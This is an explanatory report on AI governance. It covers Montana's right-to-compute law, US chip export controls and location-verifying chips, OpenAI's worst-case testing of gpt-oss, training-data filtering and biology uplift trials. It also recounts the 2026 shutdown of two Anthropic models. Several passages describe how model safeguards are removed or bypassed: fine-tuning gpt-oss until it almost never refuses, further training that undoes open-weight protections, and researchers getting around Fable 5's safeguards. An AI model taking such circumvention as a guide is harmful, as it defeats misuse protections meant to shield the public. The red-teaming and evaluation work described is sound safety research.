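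This conflict may arise on a larger scale in Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 votes. Its legislature has been considering a right-to-compute bill that would bar local governments from even keeping existing restrictions that fail the test. Towns such as Defiance and Sunbury, which banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, would have an easier time defending their rules than towns that banned all data centres.

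Developers in states without such a law have had mixed results. A Texas county repealed its data center moratorium after a federal lawsuit, apparently because Texas counties have little authority to halt projects (K&L Gates, *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center*, 2026). But a federal court largely dismissed a developer's case against Nashville's moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*), and a developer in Missouri failed to get an injunction against Springfield's (Drew, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*, 2026). Montana's test would have given the Nashville and Springfield developers a stronger argument.

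### The campaign in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where Morabito works, writes model bills that state legislators can introduce as their own. Its model Right to Compute Act is essentially identical to Montana's law, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. The model includes the risk management policy instead of the original shutdown rule, so states that copy it will adopt Montana's weaker safeguard.

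New Hampshire's legislators considered two versions of a right to compute. One was a constitutional amendment under which the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". Unlike Montana's statute, it would have bound the state legislature as well as the towns. The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026 (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2026).

The other, HB 1124, was an ordinary bill that used Montana's legal test and also invoked the state's own constitutional protection of privacy. Legislators sent it to interim study, which usually means they have shelved it, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not enacted. Republicans had sponsored the amendment, and in November they lost both chambers of the legislature, so an early revival looks unlikely. Barkley and Chinault also list bills in Ohio and South Carolina, but neither state appears to have enacted one.

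### Limits of the right

The Act does not bind the federal government. It disclaims any effect on federal law, which would take precedence under the US Constitution anyway. It therefore does not protect Montanans from US export controls on AI chips, or from a national cap on computing power if Congress passed one.

The Act does not bind private companies, so they can still refuse to supply chips, cloud computing or model weights. It also does not change copyright, patent or trade secret rights.

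The Act also does not help anyone pay for a computer. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that officials forbid from running a powerful home server without special approval. The Act would give that family a good case against a Montana agency or town, but they would still have to pay for the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. For now the right is worth most to companies that can already afford to build data centres.

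## US export controls on AI chips

Federal export controls, which Montana's law does not change, have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. They are awkward for supporters of open access because, although they are meant to hold back the Chinese military, they also restrict companies such as Moonshot that publish their models for anyone to download.

### Why regulators chose chips

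*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the first full statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Officials can also count chips and measure their performance. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits.

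Governments could use this to find out who is building powerful AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules. The paper's ideas ranged from requiring cloud companies to report large training runs to designing chips that could start a risky run only if several parties agreed. Its 19 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which were desirable.

Sastry and colleagues also anticipated several objections that libertarians now make. Monitoring how people use chips could expose private data and trade secrets, and whoever allocates computing power would become very powerful. The controls might also lose their effect, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, some small specialised models are dangerous, and excluded buyers have a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. The researchers therefore advised governments to exempt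 small-scale computing and to use these controls only against risks that justify acting in advance.

### The diffusion rule

The first controls relied too much on limiting how fast chips could exchange data, and officials underestimated what a company could do with many weaker chips, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of its H100 chip that exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The United States tightened the limits in October 2023.

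In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the government tried something much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and then made exceptions:

- Companies from 18 friendly places, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they promised to follow certain conditions.
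- For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, officials would normally refuse.
- Every other country had a cap on licensed imports until the end of 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders needed no licence, and data-centre companies that accepted strict security checks could get several times more than the cap. The Bureau set even these larger allowances about a year behind what it expected frontier training to require.

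The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau feared that a terrorist group that obtained such weights even once would have the model's full abilities permanently.

Open-weight models were exempt. The Bureau knew of none that had been trained with that much computing, thought the best ones were weaker than the best closed models, and valued what small companies and independent researchers did with them. It decided that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". The exemption also spared the government another case like Bernstein's, since nobody needed a licence to publish model weights.

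A closed model was also exempt if it was no more capable than the best published model, because anyone who might steal it could download the published one instead. A Chinese company could therefore have made a closed American model exempt by publishing a better one.

### Withdrawal and the sale of H200s

Companies were supposed to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but had not worked one out.

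The announcement left people unsure which older rules still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer line, without licences. In May 2026 the Bureau clarified that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023 and still did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In June the government applied export controls directly to two AI models, a case covered in a later section.

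The US government relaxed its policy on chip sales to China on 15 January 2026, when officials began to consider some applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The change mainly benefited Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell. A seller must show that the computing power it exports will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

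Another condition applies to buyers that rent out the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that the weights of models trained on those chips may not go to users the licence does not name, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop the buyer's customers from publishing open-weight models without American permission. The earlier diffusion rule had not restricted published weights.

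### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips in another country over the internet. For nearly twenty years the Bureau had not counted selling computing time as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the Bureau's authority to remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill still needed Senate approval.

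The Bureau took a different approach in November, with a rule that regulates the chips instead of the rental. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The rule also applies to anyone who uses chips already abroad for this purpose. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

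In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents its rule on remote access as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing limits on shipments. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that attention was drawn to this gap by the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

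"Significant" means more than about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A cluster of this size costs millions of dollars, so the rule doesn't affect hobbyists, but it covers far more than frontier training. It also seems to count the chips used by all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so a small Chinese firm could lose access because of how much the others use.

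The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one. Sastry and colleagues had warned about this kind of concentration. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on closed weights.

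### Chips that report their location

A licence cannot stop a buyer from reselling chips to a smuggler. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they had ended up in a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods: inspections, statements by the company, and "pings".

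In a ping system, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

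Inspections would intrude less on the chip but might be easier to cheat. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a dishonest owner would have time to prepare. That version would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

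People who believe in property rights can object that the owner of such a chip has paid for a machine that sends information about them to a foreign government. The chip's location alone reveals little, since a large data centre is hard to hide. The greater worry is that governments could later require chips to report what they are computing, or to work only with approval. Sastry and colleagues discuss both possibilities, and Vitalik Buterin's plan for slowing AI in an emergency depends on the second.

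The committee's text covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so it would not apply to a computer in Montana. But manufacturers might find it cheaper to build the same mechanism into every chip. Congress could then extend the requirement to American owners without making anyone replace their hardware. A ban on using the mechanism for anything except determining a chip's location would reduce this danger, though a later Congress could repeal the ban.

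The AI Overwatch Act, which would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, may soon become law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House's text includes all three, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

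### The libertarian critique and Amodei's answer

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology researcher at the Cato Institute, criticised the diffusion rule in Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*. He argued that a lot of training does not by itself make a model intelligent or risky, and that closing foreign markets would cost American companies the revenue they need for research, so the country would eventually fall behind. The magazine added that the ban on selling powerful chips to China had not stopped DeepSeek from building R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

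DeepSeek's R1 model is weaker evidence against export controls than it appears. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on Nvidia H800 chips, and US rules allowed the sale of H800s to China until October 2023. This shows that the first controls were badly designed, but not that a company can build such a model without good chips.

The argument about revenue is stronger against a rule that capped sales to most of the world than against one aimed at China. AI companies elsewhere want more chips than they can get, so Nvidia can sell to them instead. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began approaching American customers. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen 7% since the end of October, according to an index in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the rule caused the drop, it may have helped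 American start-ups that struggle to find chips for running open models. But AI shares also fell sharply in November, so demand may have weakened for other reasons.

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, writing in *Truth on the Market*, calls the chip controls "expensive speed bumps" that push Chinese companies to replace their American suppliers. He expects China to make up for weaker chips with abundant electricity and worries that other countries will adopt Chinese hardware and software.

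His best evidence is a study by Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen of the 2007 "China Rule", which restricted certain American exports for Chinese military use. The controls reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term. But the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies.

Research spending and patents show effort, and perhaps some progress, but not whether Chinese firms caught up with the suppliers they had lost. Advanced chips may also be harder to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list. Huawei surprised American officials in September 2023 with a phone whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. But in November 2026 Chinese AI companies were still renting American chips abroad, which suggests that Chinese chips were worse or scarcer.

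Dario Amodei wants the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, he calls this the "most efficient and direct way" to keep authoritarian governments from building better AI than America's and using it for military superiority or repression. He argues that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself and that, because of scaling laws, it cannot overtake the United States without American ones.

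Amodei accepts that Chinese companies can get within a few months of the frontier, partly through distillation (training on the outputs of American models). A strong Chinese model therefore does not refute his claim, but it does limit what the controls can achieve. If a model a few months behind the frontier can help someone make a pathogen, denying China the lead gives the rest of the world only those few months to prepare.

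Stout concedes that controls can give the United States time, and says their value depends on how it uses that time. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. If AI becomes powerful enough to decide a military contest by 2030, a delay of two or three years could matter enormously. If that takes until 2050, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, partly because of the controls.

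### What Moonshot expects

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he added that it had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). If Kratsios is right, the controls had serious gaps, but Moonshot also thought the American chips were worth the trouble of obtaining them.

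In November, people familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion weights that month. The new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later, though one source blamed part of the existing delay on American companies' measures against distillation.

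These are forecasts from unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect, and Chinese companies want the United States to relax it. They are still evidence against the view that chip controls achieve nothing. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average is six months. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by only about three months if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, and by more if a chip shortage also made its models weaker.

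Chinese developers can limit the damage by making smaller models more capable. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, matches models three or four times as large. Sastry and colleagues had expected such improvements to weaken chip controls over time. The evidence supports a claim between Stout's and Amodei's. The controls probably slow Chinese developers by months, but nobody has shown that they can keep China behind permanently.

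### Open models at home, controls abroad

Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants strict controls on chips. The diffusion rule similarly restricted chips but exempted published weights. Stout rejects both kinds of restriction.

A strict believer in property rights would naturally side with Stout, because on that view an American company should be free to sell its chips to willing buyers abroad. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power faces a harder choice. An authoritarian state with the world's best AI would be close to the worst outcome Jeremy Howard could imagine, and denying that state chips might prevent it. But a licensing system also lets one government decide who in the rest of the world has access to compute. The diffusion rule would have limited the supply of chips to democracies such as India and Brazil, which had not threatened the United States.

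The two policies are also difficult to separate because most of the capable open-weight models that Americans download are Chinese. Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish them. Dean Ball, quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, calls China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". Moonshot can let other firms host its models, but it needs its own or rented computers to train the next one, and the November rule aims to deny it those. If the rule works, Americans will have fewer new open models to download unless companies elsewhere publish more.

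## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the added danger of open weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Until then, American companies had released few capable open-weight models. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous and measured how far they got. Both sides of the dispute over open access need such measurements, because the case for or against a release depends on how much harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do.

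### Marginal risk and its weakness

Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that governments and developers should judge open models by their marginal risk, comparing each release with the closed models and other technologies people already have.

To measure marginal risk, a tester picks a specific harm and type of attacker, such as a novice who wants to make a pathogen. The tester measures how far such people get with search engines, textbooks, existing models and whatever experts will tell them, and then how far they get when they also have the new model.

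How much danger an open-weight release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with the web alone, 8% with the best model they can already download, and 9% with the new one. The new model adds four percentage points over the web alone but only one over the existing model. A developer deciding whether to publish should look mainly at the one point, since withholding the model would still leave novices at 8%. But this comparison doesn't establish whether 8% was acceptable in the first place.

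Bengio and colleagues also point out in their 2026 report that small increases add up. If every release raises the novices' success rate by a tenth, no single release looks alarming, but 20 releases raise a rate of 5% to 34%. Each developer could truthfully say that a rival had already published something nearly as dangerous.

A fixed ceiling on absolute risk would stop this, but once somebody has published a model above the ceiling, it would also block later releases that add no risk. Measuring both absolute and added risk therefore seems sensible, and that is roughly what OpenAI did.

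### How OpenAI tested its own model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The company also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known threat.

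Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They played the part of an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. They produced versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused a harmful request, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

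The biology tests covered mistakes in laboratory protocols, experiments that had gone wrong, practical know-how, and the stages of creating a biological threat. The modified model beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on know-how and scored below it on everything else. It also scored below human experts at spotting mistakes in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, helped run four more tests, on which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

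The modified gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. But on most tests, an existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version that OpenAI meant to publish. The comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, because the team did not give R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 the same harmful training.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the model improved by less than the margin of error and still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. On five simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. The modified model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Developers were working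 hard to fix these same faults so they could sell better assistants, which makes the result less reassuring.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High capability level in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

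On this evidence the decision looks reasonable, but the margin in biology was small. OpenAI had placed o3 just below High, and in July 2025 it had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that a series of releases could reach it without a clear jump in any one of them.

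OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its methods. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

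METR's review was also narrow in other ways. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, considered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. It also did not consider an organisation with more money than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then publishes the retrained model.

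An advantage of open weights is that people can now download gpt-oss-120b and repeat much of the work. But they could do so only after the release, when it was too late to act on a bad result. By one later count, people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

OpenAI had also tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biological text from the training data and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology datasets. The researchers found little measurable effect. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut the biology data in this way.

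O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got better results with a more drastic version of the idea. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, software first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless. A more selective version, in which a small AI model rechecked suspicious documents, needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

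The filtered models learned far less about biological threats. They did no better than chance on questions designed to prevent guessing from the list of answers. Their general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably decline. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training a model on false information about the same subjects, but this worked no better than leaving the subjects out.

The filtered models also resisted tampering through 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of threat-related text, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless text, which a company might do to adapt a model, did not restore the missing knowledge, although it did wear down one defence that developers add after training.

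O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The harmless stand-in material they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material might take more expertise to produce. As with Evo 2, the protection lasts only while the missing material stays hard to get.

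A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user gives it. Someone who has already found the right paper needs less help, but a novice may still need a model to explain it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, stopped every attack. Their models were also much smaller than current ones such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights. A larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining training data.

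In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list such questions among 16 unsolved problems. They suspect that a filter's details matter a great deal, which may explain why OpenAI's failed, but developers publish too little about their filters to settle the question. They also doubt that filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, because both need much the same knowledge.

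Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so developers can only hope to make this harder. Other unsolved problems they list include how to test models against realistic tampering and how to release a model in stages, so that its developer can watch for problems before giving up control.

### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Test scores don't show what a person can do with a model's help. Until recently, the best evidence of that came from small trials, most of which found little benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, another that year with 30 experts, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people, none of which found a significant benefit. One exception was Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people using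 the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people without it.

Two larger studies from February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

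The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Supporters of open weights could also cite the study's finding that nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, even though several of the main ones were closed models with safeguards. If people can get such help from closed models anyway, publishing the weights of a similar model adds less danger.

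*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, and the rest also had the best models of the time, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

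| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest drop to a 2.6-fold increase. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

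The two studies are compatible if AI helps more with planning than with lab work. Many people find this reassuring because nobody can download the manual skill that experiments require. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so part of the reassuring result may reflect errors that developers have since corrected.

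Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites work showing that frontier models can now accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance removes one of the known reasons for failure, though it doesn't guarantee success.

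Developers have begun to use marginal risk in their own release decisions. The AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic virus, using either an early version of its Beam model or Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the study was not statistically significant, yet concludes from it that neither model offers novices material help. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, because it could easily have missed a real effect. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either one helps novices beyond what they could find on the web.

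The most useful new evidence would come from a large laboratory trial with current models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one every six months, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise them. It adds that nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. There is also little evidence on how much AI helps people who already have scientific training, though they would probably be more dangerous than novices.

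Real cases are also hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked five scientists' uses of Claude that might have supported weapons work (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). If those scientists had been running a downloaded model, no company would have seen their requests.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote that they knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as of July 2025, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The warning is fair, though supporters of openness can reasonably answer that, by this standard, no amount of safe use would count as proof. Harm short of catastrophe is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

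### How far open models lag behind

The best closed models show roughly what people will be able to download later. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap between closed and open-weight models at less than a year, based on general benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate for cyber capabilities was shorter, at four to seven months. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These estimates measure different things, but they suggest the gap has narrowed.

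This gap makes a December 2026 result from the Institute important for open weights, even though the models tested are closed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that both OpenAI models broke into the Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The Institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. Sixteen months earlier, Wallace and colleagues had found that every model they tested failed on much easier networks.

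If the July estimate still holds, and developers keep publishing their best models, people could download a model with similar abilities between April and July 2027. The Institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, which is the right way to predict what an open-weight model could do. But the attack was easier than most real ones because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

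An attacker would also need enough computing power to run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the computing power and expertise needed for the largest open-weight models confine much of the risk to well-resourced groups. This protection is probably temporary, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, yet they want developers to apply stricter limits to open releases than to closed ones.

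The gap could also widen, because the November chip rule may slow Chinese developers and any developer could decide to keep its next model closed. No estimate published since July appears to account for either possibility.

### Whether openness helps defenders

Supporters of open weights often answer that defenders will have the same models. This argument is strong in software, where a company can search its own code for flaws before an attacker does. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that finds unknown flaws and reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Tse and colleagues note that a hospital that cannot send its data to an outside company can run an open-weight model on its own machines.

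Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, doubts that this will be enough. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard every way in and cannot yet fully trust AI tools on critical systems. An early poll of experts also suggested that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

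Finding flaws has also become much easier than fixing them. VulnCheck, a security firm, examined Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Many maintainers are volunteers, and customers still have to install each patch once it is released.

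Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded by mid-November 2026, and that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%. Because the total has more than doubled, that share means about twice as many exploited flaws.

These figures concern AI in general. Defenders can use closed models too, so the case for openness depends on how many lack access to closed models, cannot afford them or cannot trust them with their data. No study seems to have measured this. The lag between closed and open models may help defenders by giving those with access to the best closed models several months to repair software before everyone else has similar tools. At the present rate, they would repair only a small part of the backlog in that time.

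Defenders need much more time in biology. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first Western countries authorised vaccines that December, which was very fast for a vaccine. Vaccinating most of the world took well over another year. AI might speed up vaccine design, but the slow steps come afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

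Some biological defences can be ready before an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can watch for outbreaks and stockpile medicines. Most of these measures don't require open model weights, though open models may help poorer countries develop them. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures would work against AI-assisted attacks.

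A developer need not be equally open in cybersecurity and biology. If filtering works on large models as it did on small ones, a company could publish a model that is good at repairing software but contains little information about dangerous viruses. Defenders would get most of the benefit in cybersecurity, where they can respond quickly. The model would still help people attack software, because nobody knows how to train a model to find flaws only for those who intend to fix them.

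## The 2026 order that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by that night no customer could use either. The government had to write to only one company because both models were closed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model such as gpt-oss once it has been released.

### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

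In April Anthropic had announced that an earlier Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, this started the process that led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

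The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

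The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. (Willison 2026).

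The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Repairing the safeguard would not have addressed this separate reason for the lockdown.

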